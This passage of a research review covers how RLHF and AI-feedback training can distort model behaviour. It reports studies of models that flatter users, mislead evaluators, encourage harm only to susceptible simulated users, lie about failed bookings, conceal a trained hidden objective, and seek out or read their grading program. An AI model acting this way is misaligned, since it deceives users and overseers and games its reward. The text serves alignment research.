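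Until recently, it was unclear how many comparisons a given amount of optimization needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many answers whose true scores follow a bell curve. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent. The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, because optimizing beyond that point adds nothing and risks doing harm. They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It also held when they added noise to the labels.

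Dropping the reward network doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 for direct preference optimization.

These experiments measure only prediction error. They treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they don't model a rater who likes a wrong answer.

### Whether raters favor agreement

The judgment error that researchers have studied most is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out comparisons,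 about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and they also favored truthful answers.

When the user is right, a true answer also agrees with the user, so whether raters value truth or agreement more affects the outcome only when the user is wrong. A test that averages over all users will therefore understate the pressure to agree with users who are wrong and overstate it for users who are right.

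*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded agreement according to whether the user's claim was valid. Across three preference datasets, the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data pushes models toward agreement in some contexts, depending on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters, rather than teaching flattery uniformly. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

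Even small reward margins can matter, because training can magnify them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that, to a first approximation, training makes a policy more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's stated belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. If a share s of the starting model's answers endorse the belief and earn g more on average, light optimization raises that share by about s(1 − s)·g/λ, where a larger λ means lighter optimization. With s at 10 percent, g = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the share rises from 10 to about 12 percent. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps were common and behavior drifted in every configuration.

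*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) claims that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. It argues that a rater's single choice has to reflect everything they care about, and that this choice still favors agreement because agreement looks like quality. The claim is right about more data of the same kind, as the 60 percent example shows, but it seems too strong for comparisons in general. Raters in Anthropic's data did reward truth, and raters who have time to check the facts, or who have no stake in the user's belief, might give it more weight.

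### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

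OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 described an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

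OpenAI has not published the weights of the signals or separate tests of each change, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs data contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Thumbs data differs from paid comparisons because the user who clicks is rating an answer that may confirm or challenge their own belief, sees only one answer, and often can't tell whether it is true.

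OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations and its trial with a small group of users both gave good results. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same kind of approval that the update had trained on. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned in 2019 that an audit can lose its independence from the system it checks in this way. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to compare with their impressions. It followed the users' positive feedback and later said this was the wrong decision.

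### What raters' approval carries with it

Flattery is only one thing that can make raters' approval differ from quality. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. A reward model that predicts its raters well will reproduce the effects of all five.

Human judgment is biased and depends on context. An irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates toward it, and they tend to stop looking once an answer seems good enough. Voudouris and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, that the same biases distort the feedback used to train commercial AI systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied work on these biases to judgments of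 open-ended text, so the size of the effect there is largely unknown.

They also list plural and contested values, which need not involve any mistake. The well-off students who disliked reading about the Pell Grant were right that the information was useless to them, but a reward model fitted to everyone's choices learned to leave it out.

Raters have limited attention and throughput, so one with forty long answers to judge will skim some of them, and a policy can earn approval with answers that look good when skimmed. Raters' limited counterfactual reasoning matters most for advice. To judge whether a chatbot was right to suggest leaving a job, a rater would have to imagine how staying would have turned out.

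The last bottleneck is expertise-limited verification, which occurs when people lack the expertise to check the work. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5 percent of items, compared with 65.3 percent for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They picked tasks that models often got wrong, so ordinary rating work is probably easier. But developers would most want reliable labels on items like these.

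### Replacing the learned rater

The most direct way to fix a stale simulator is to collect new human comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, people went on comparing new clips as the policy improved. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which could lead to endless rallies. Fresh labels correct this kind of prediction error because they cover the answers the policy now gives. They don't correct judgment error, so if 60 percent of raters still prefer the confident wrong answer, the new comparisons will reproduce the gap of 0.405.

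The cost of good labels also limits how often developers can do this. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes that cost as the main obstacle to scaling RLHF and the reason for using language models as raters.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists procedures that might improve the labels themselves, including pooling several raters, weighting their votes by confidence, letting them discuss an answer, and giving them more time. Majority voting averages out random slips but amplifies a shared bias. If each of 25 raters independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the wrong answer, the majority prefers it 85 percent of the time. Discussion or more time could help in the second case if it brought each rater's chance of error below half. Weighting by agreement or confidence works only if the surer raters are more often right.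 In Shi and colleagues' data, when an item that a committee got right was compared with one it got wrong, the committee agreed more strongly on the right one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Developers can also train several reward models and have the policy maximize their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. An odd answer that exploits a flaw in one model then earns little, because the others probably don't share the flaw. Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it, because models trained on the same data make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the raters themselves are biased, so every model learns the same 0.405 and there is no disagreement to penalize.

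Another approach replaces the bare score with a written critique followed by a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 percent or more of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, including 26 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent for one small open model. A model can easily guess the better of two answers without sound reasoning, whereas a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that a right one usually implies right working. A critique can also be accurate but overlook an important flaw, for example by praising the upbeat tone of a message to a friend who has lost his job without noticing that the message belittles his pain.

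Their fix gives the reward model full reward only if its verdict is correct and the main points of its critique overlap enough with those in a critique a person wrote. Because human critiques are expensive, they also train a second network to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and use its predictions where no human critique exists. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks. It also adds another model of human judgment to the pipeline, so one network predicts which points raters would raise and another predicts which answer they would choose. Written reasons make some judgment errors easier to spot, since a developer can read that a rater chose an answer for its confident tone. But the reward still depends on resembling human critiques, so the reward model gets no credit for finding a fault that people routinely miss.

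A narrower option is to keep the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest such correction that stops sycophancy from growing. In the 60 percent example, if the user believes the wrong answer, the penalty is 0.405, equal to the reward gap. The developer has to know which bias to look for and be able to detect it in each answer. A detector that can't tell whether the user is right would also penalize justified agreement.

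Finally, developers can keep the raters but give them help from a model. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from a model in random order, each with a short rationale. Other raters worked through a task that a model had divided into parts and mostly filled in. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters made different errors. On items that the comparison model got wrong, committees were right about 36 percent of the time without help and 21 to 22 percent with it. Committees with help also caught fewer of the dangerous robot plans. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, a reward model trained on assisted raters would partly be predicting the assistant's judgments. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on the model more appropriately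 when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

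## Models of the evaluator that systems form during training

A network can form a model of its evaluator during training if knowing about the evaluator helps it score higher, even when the training method is formally specified without a human model. The evaluator may be a user, a paid rater, a reward model or a program that checks answers.

Suppose a chatbot advises 100 users, and training rewards it for each thumbs-up. Ninety-eight users approve only of honest advice, and two approve only of flattery. A policy that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that flatters everyone gets 2. A policy that recognizes the two users from how they write, and flatters only them, gets 100. The policy that maximizes reward therefore has to distinguish users by how they judge, even though the reward function only counts thumbs-up.

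The chatbot gets the extra reward only because some users reward the wrong thing and it has evidence about which ones do. If every user approved of exactly the right answers, a chatbot that knew the subject would get no extra reward from knowing about the user.

A policy can fit an evaluator's errors without representing the evaluator. If shoppers like red apples and growers replant the trees whose apples sell best, the apples get redder without containing any model of the shoppers. Training can favor confident-sounding answers in the same way. To show that a network models its evaluator, researchers need evidence that the network holds information about the evaluator and that its output depends on that information.

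### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which a system could use a model of its evaluator instead of reporting honestly.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the swap or the tampering into account, so its internal state contains information, called latent knowledge, that people can't see on camera.

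To extract that knowledge, engineers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, for example by looking up what the predictor represents at the pedestal's position. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

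| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | No | Yes | None, because people can't tell |

If people label 1,000 easy cases correctly, both reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, match every label, so the training loss doesn't favor either. If people mislabel ten of the cases, the loss favors the simulator, which reproduces the mistakes and still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the tie is already enough to cause the problem.

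### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues developed the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable network for which that method would fail. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, so a counterexample shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work.

The first remedy is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the result using their knowledge of what they did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter could simulate an extremely careful observer who checks every trick a person could think of. That reporter would match all the labels and then fail when the system used a fact of physics that nobody knows.

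The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more about the world. Christiano and colleagues allow that this might work, but note that training a network may discover things with far less computation than any process people can follow. If computation is limited, the best-informed people would still know less than the predictor, and a reporter could simulate them. A third remedy, imitative generalization, searches for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. The best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people could not use it to answer the question.

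Since better data may not separate the two reporters, the alternative is to find a property that only the direct translator has and reward it. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such ideas and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists the main families, each with a counterexample:

- Reward answers that change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for the real diamond and the perfect fake. A simulator could pass by choosing at random among the possibilities a person would consider, with the internal state as the source of randomness.
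- Penalize a reporter if another network can easily use its internals to predict what people will say. A scrambled version of the human simulator would be hard for the other network to use, and might still be simpler than a direct translator.
- Compress the predictor's state until it is enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the video. An efficient compressor might itself simulate a person and discard whatever that person would not notice.
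- Penalize sudden changes of answer. If a thief raises a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the movement is too quick to see, though the theft has hardly changed. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the state and a large change to the world.

The second and third families try to remove the human model directly. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether the counterexample to compression is computationally feasible, and expected that in practice a compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The contest settled these questions by argument, without training any networks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) studied the problem experimentally using probes, simple classifiers trained to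 read a property from a network's internal activations.

### Answers that convince without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimizing for approval makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

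The programming reward was an explicit model of human reviewers. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. For the story questions, they used two learned reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers.

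| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

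*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, weakens the story results. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Training could therefore hardly improve accuracy, which left persuasion as the way to raise reward. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reran the version that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

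They did not repeat the human evaluations, retest the specialized reward model or retrain the programming models, although the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often lack information too. The measurements of human error still hold for the models that Wen's team trained. These measurements show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

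Neither version of the experiment shows that the systems formed a model of the raters. They had no information about individual evaluators, and selection for convincing arguments could explain the results, as with the apples. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that detects flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it on cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. This suggests that their models differ internally from the deliberately trained one, but the probe wasn't designed to detect a representation of the evaluator, so it can't rule one out.

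### Targeting a small group of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a model information about its evaluators. The model was a safety-trained chatbot with 8 billion parameters, which they trained repeatedly with the KTO method on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users. In some conversations the user wanted support for a harmful habit, and in others the user wanted a booking that, unknown to them, had failed. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the habit or claim that the booking had gone through.

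The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the other users as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. After training, it answered differently when given two profiles that differed only in character traits. The effect persisted when the notes no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

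This is better evidence of an emergent model than Wen and colleagues' results, because changing the description of the user changes the answer. The network distinguishes users who reward harmful support from users who don't, but it could do so by simply associating certain phrases with certain answers, without a broader model of the person. The users were also simulated, and the notes may have made them easier to tell apart than real people. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback.

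With 2 percent of users susceptible, the chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's, so the benchmarks did not reveal the harmful behavior. They don't contain the cues that set it off.

### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a known objective to test whether auditors could find that objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and, finally, to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three identified the objective.

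*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. Five biases appeared in the documents but were left out of the later training on exploitation, and after that training the model exploited these five as well. It had combined information from the documents about what reward models score highly with training that rewarded it for exploiting other biases. A set of separate habits would not explain this, so the model's behavior depended on its information about the evaluator. After training to conceal its objective, the model almost never admitted to it under automated questioning.

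Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. One feature was active both where the model exploited any of several unrelated biases and on the documents that described them. The same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so its meaning isn't clear, and they did not test whether changing it alters behavior. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. Applied to the hidden-objective model, this method picked out words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin", the programming language in one of the invented biases, and "AI", the common theme.

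The audit shows that a network can hold a general model of its evaluator and act on it. The researchers put that model there on purpose, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary training produces one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike whenever users and grader want the same thing. To tell these apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then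 writes code in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the behavior depends on beliefs about the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

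They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
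|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief at the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high at the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while their choices between other parties changed little. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make behavior depend on beliefs about the grader without anyone intending it. The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks in a model that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety. As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate at the early checkpoint.

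### Looking for the evaluator inside the network

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trained probes for 13 attributes of the user on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A compressed "user vector" kept nearly all the information about these attributes that the probes could read from the full internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish tests from real use. In every model it examined, a probe on at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it would score a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). Fine-tuned models generally scored higher than the base model.

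A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing with steering, which pushes a network's internal state in a chosen direction to see whether its output changes. In all three models tested, the directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment were not the ones that best changed the model's behavior. Representations of users or graders may behave differently, but a successful probe alone is weak evidence that they affect the output.

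Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's 2026 findings on grader awareness in its models. A monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model had been earning part of its reward by using information about the grader.

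### Whether developers can remove an emergent model

One option is to withhold information about the evaluator from the model. Williams and colleagues consider paid annotators less open to exploitation than users because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only what works on annotators in general. In the example of the 100 users, a policy that can't tell them apart does best by being honest with all of them. Withholding information doesn't help against an error that most evaluators share, such as the 60 percent preference for a confident wrong answer.

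Information about the evaluator is also hard to withhold from a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, because the person who rates the answer wrote the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in some episodes without any mention of grading, which suggests that a network may infer a grader from the task itself.

Checking answers by means other than a rater's judgment removes much of the reward for persuasion. Wen and colleagues' models improved when the reward was true correctness. In the rerun by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, which also used a newer language model, accuracy rose well above chance only when both the policy and the reward model had the full story. However, this approach requires a way to check answers, and the check becomes the new evaluator. The synthetic documents about o3 described its grader as an automated program that scores code, and the late checkpoint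 followed that program's supposed preferences over those of people. Some o3 checkpoints also searched for the grading program and read it. A model trained on a verifiable reward can therefore still have a reason to model the checker, even if it no longer has one to model a rater's weaknesses.

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harmful behavior while keeping the user ratings. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, reduced the harm only slightly but improved scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

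Højmark and colleagues expect penalties for bad behavior to have a similar weakness. A model that already predicts what the grader will reward earns high reward, so training cannot penalize the strategy behind its answers. Punishing a particular failure may only update the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting. They cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

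Developers could also try to suppress the representation. The steering test on Claude Fable 5 shows that this can change behavior but lower reward somewhat. If Sadeghi and Becker's result extends to graders, suppressing the direction a probe uses to detect the representation could leave much of the representation's influence on behavior in place.

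## Replacing the human rater with a language model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares answers in place of a human rater, and the rest of RLHF can stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The main motive is cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as people's.

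### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a chatbot to handle harmful requests well without asking people which answers were harmful, so they wrote 16 principles in plain English, called a constitution, and applied them in two stages.

The first stage produces example answers. The researchers began with a chatbot trained only for helpfulness, using human comparisons. When given prompts that invite a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, it typically complied. They then had the chatbot criticize its own answer by a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. After several rounds of this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

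In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and both answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is that A wins with probability 0.75. They combined 182,831 such labels about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and then trained the policy as in RLHF.

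"Constitutional AI" also tested letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The model's probabilities were then almost always near 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40 and 60 percent worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this limits the score gap implied by any one label to 0.405. Like the choice of β, the cap is a designer's assumption about how much to trust a rater.

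Paid workers then compared the finished chatbots and, at a given level of helpfulness, found those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. The workers who had labeled harm for the older chatbots tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the new testers were told to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers.

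The AI-trained chatbots were almost never evasive, but with too much training they scolded people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of their replies. The new reward model evidently scored reassurance too highly, as the earlier human raters had done with evasion.

### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from a language model, then had people judge the results. The model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and it compared each pair of answers in both orders.

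| Result according to people | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to risky prompts rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful replies, so the two methods performed about equally well. Training on both kinds of labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

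"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tests a version without a reward model, called direct RLAIF. The language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the probability it gives each number. If it puts half the probability on 7 and half on 9, the reward is 8. For helpful replies, the rater was the same network as the policy before this training, and people still preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 66 percent of the time. The network could already recognize better answers than it usually wrote, and training made it write more of them.

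On some tasks, model raters agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues measured this on summaries. Later, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested agreement between a model and people on whether a chatbot's reply violates a given rule, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested it on how good an argument is.

| Task | Model's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
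|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 78% | 73–77% |
| Spotting rule violations | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Judging arguments | 72.0% (with the majority) | 56.0% |

Two of these rows make the model look better relative to people than it should. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are presumably easier, while the human figure covers the whole dataset. For arguments, the model's figure is its agreement with a majority vote, which is easier to match than one person's choice. When there are two options, people who each side with the more common view 67 percent of the time agree with one another only 56 percent of the time. A fair human score to compare with the model's 72 percent is therefore about 67 percent, which leaves the model slightly ahead.

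Model judges do worse on expert work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared them with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts 50 percent of the time, and a vote of three models agreed 69 percent of the time. On medical answers in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), model graders scored 0.67 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.73 against each other on the same measure.

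Voting does not always help. Like an ensemble of reward models, a vote cannot remove an error that the models share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight models not tuned for the task. Their majority vote was no better than the best single model on one measure of agreement with people (47.9 against 48.1) and barely better on the other (50.4 against 50.3). A model with only 8 billion parameters, tuned on human preferences, beat them all, scoring 50.5 and 55.8 on the same two measures.

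Model raters also seem better at standing in for a crowd than for an individual. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model that had seen some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions predicted that buyer's other choices correctly 61.6 percent of the time. The paper describes this accuracy as too low for the model to replace human evaluation.

### Grading by rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. Experts or models write the criteria, and a language model checks an answer against each. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, the reward is

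reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

"Rubrics as Rewards" used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and to mark each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The weights were set by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a child's fever has two essential criteria, one criterion of every other kind, and a total weight of 3.9. An answer that recommends an unsafe dose but meets every other criterion earns 3.0 / 3.9, or 0.77. A safe answer that misses only one essential criterion earns 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74. The policy would learn to prefer the unsafe answer because of a weight that a person chose.

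Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on a plain 1-to-10 rating gave a score of 23.9 percent. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8 percent, while rubrics written by a model gave 35.9 percent with a reference answer and 32.0 percent without one. A model could replace the person who writes the criteria, but it did best when given a reference answer. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward in training and graded the tests.

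### Where human judgment remains

RLAIF can remove the human rater from the training loop, but it still relies on a model of human judgment, which the language model that replaces the rater acquired from its training text. This emergent model takes the place of one trained explicitly on human judgments. The principle about the wise and friendly person makes the substitution explicit, since the feedback model can answer only by representing how such a person would speak.

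The language model that acts as the rater has often been trained on human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, the chatbot that criticized its own answers had learned to be helpful from such comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates the human rater. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer, and the program picks an answer at random using that probability. The simulated rater therefore contains both a learned model of human judgment and an explicit one, the Bradley–Terry formula.

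Somebody also has to write the principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group of people should redo them. A shorter list leaves more to the rater's judgment. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trained a model with the single principle "do what's best for humanity". That principle gives almost no guidance on which answer is better, so the verdicts must come from what the rater has already learned about people's ideas of good and harm.

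Finally, people decide whether to trust the rater, mostly by checking whether its verdicts match their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models as their standard of correct grading. They justified this on the grounds that the panel's agreement with medical and scientific experts fell within the range of the experts' agreement with each other.

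### Which errors a policy can learn to use

Some errors remain when a language model replaces the human rater. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on human feedback and on AI feedback both gave longer answers than the starting model, although both still outperformed it after a correction for length.

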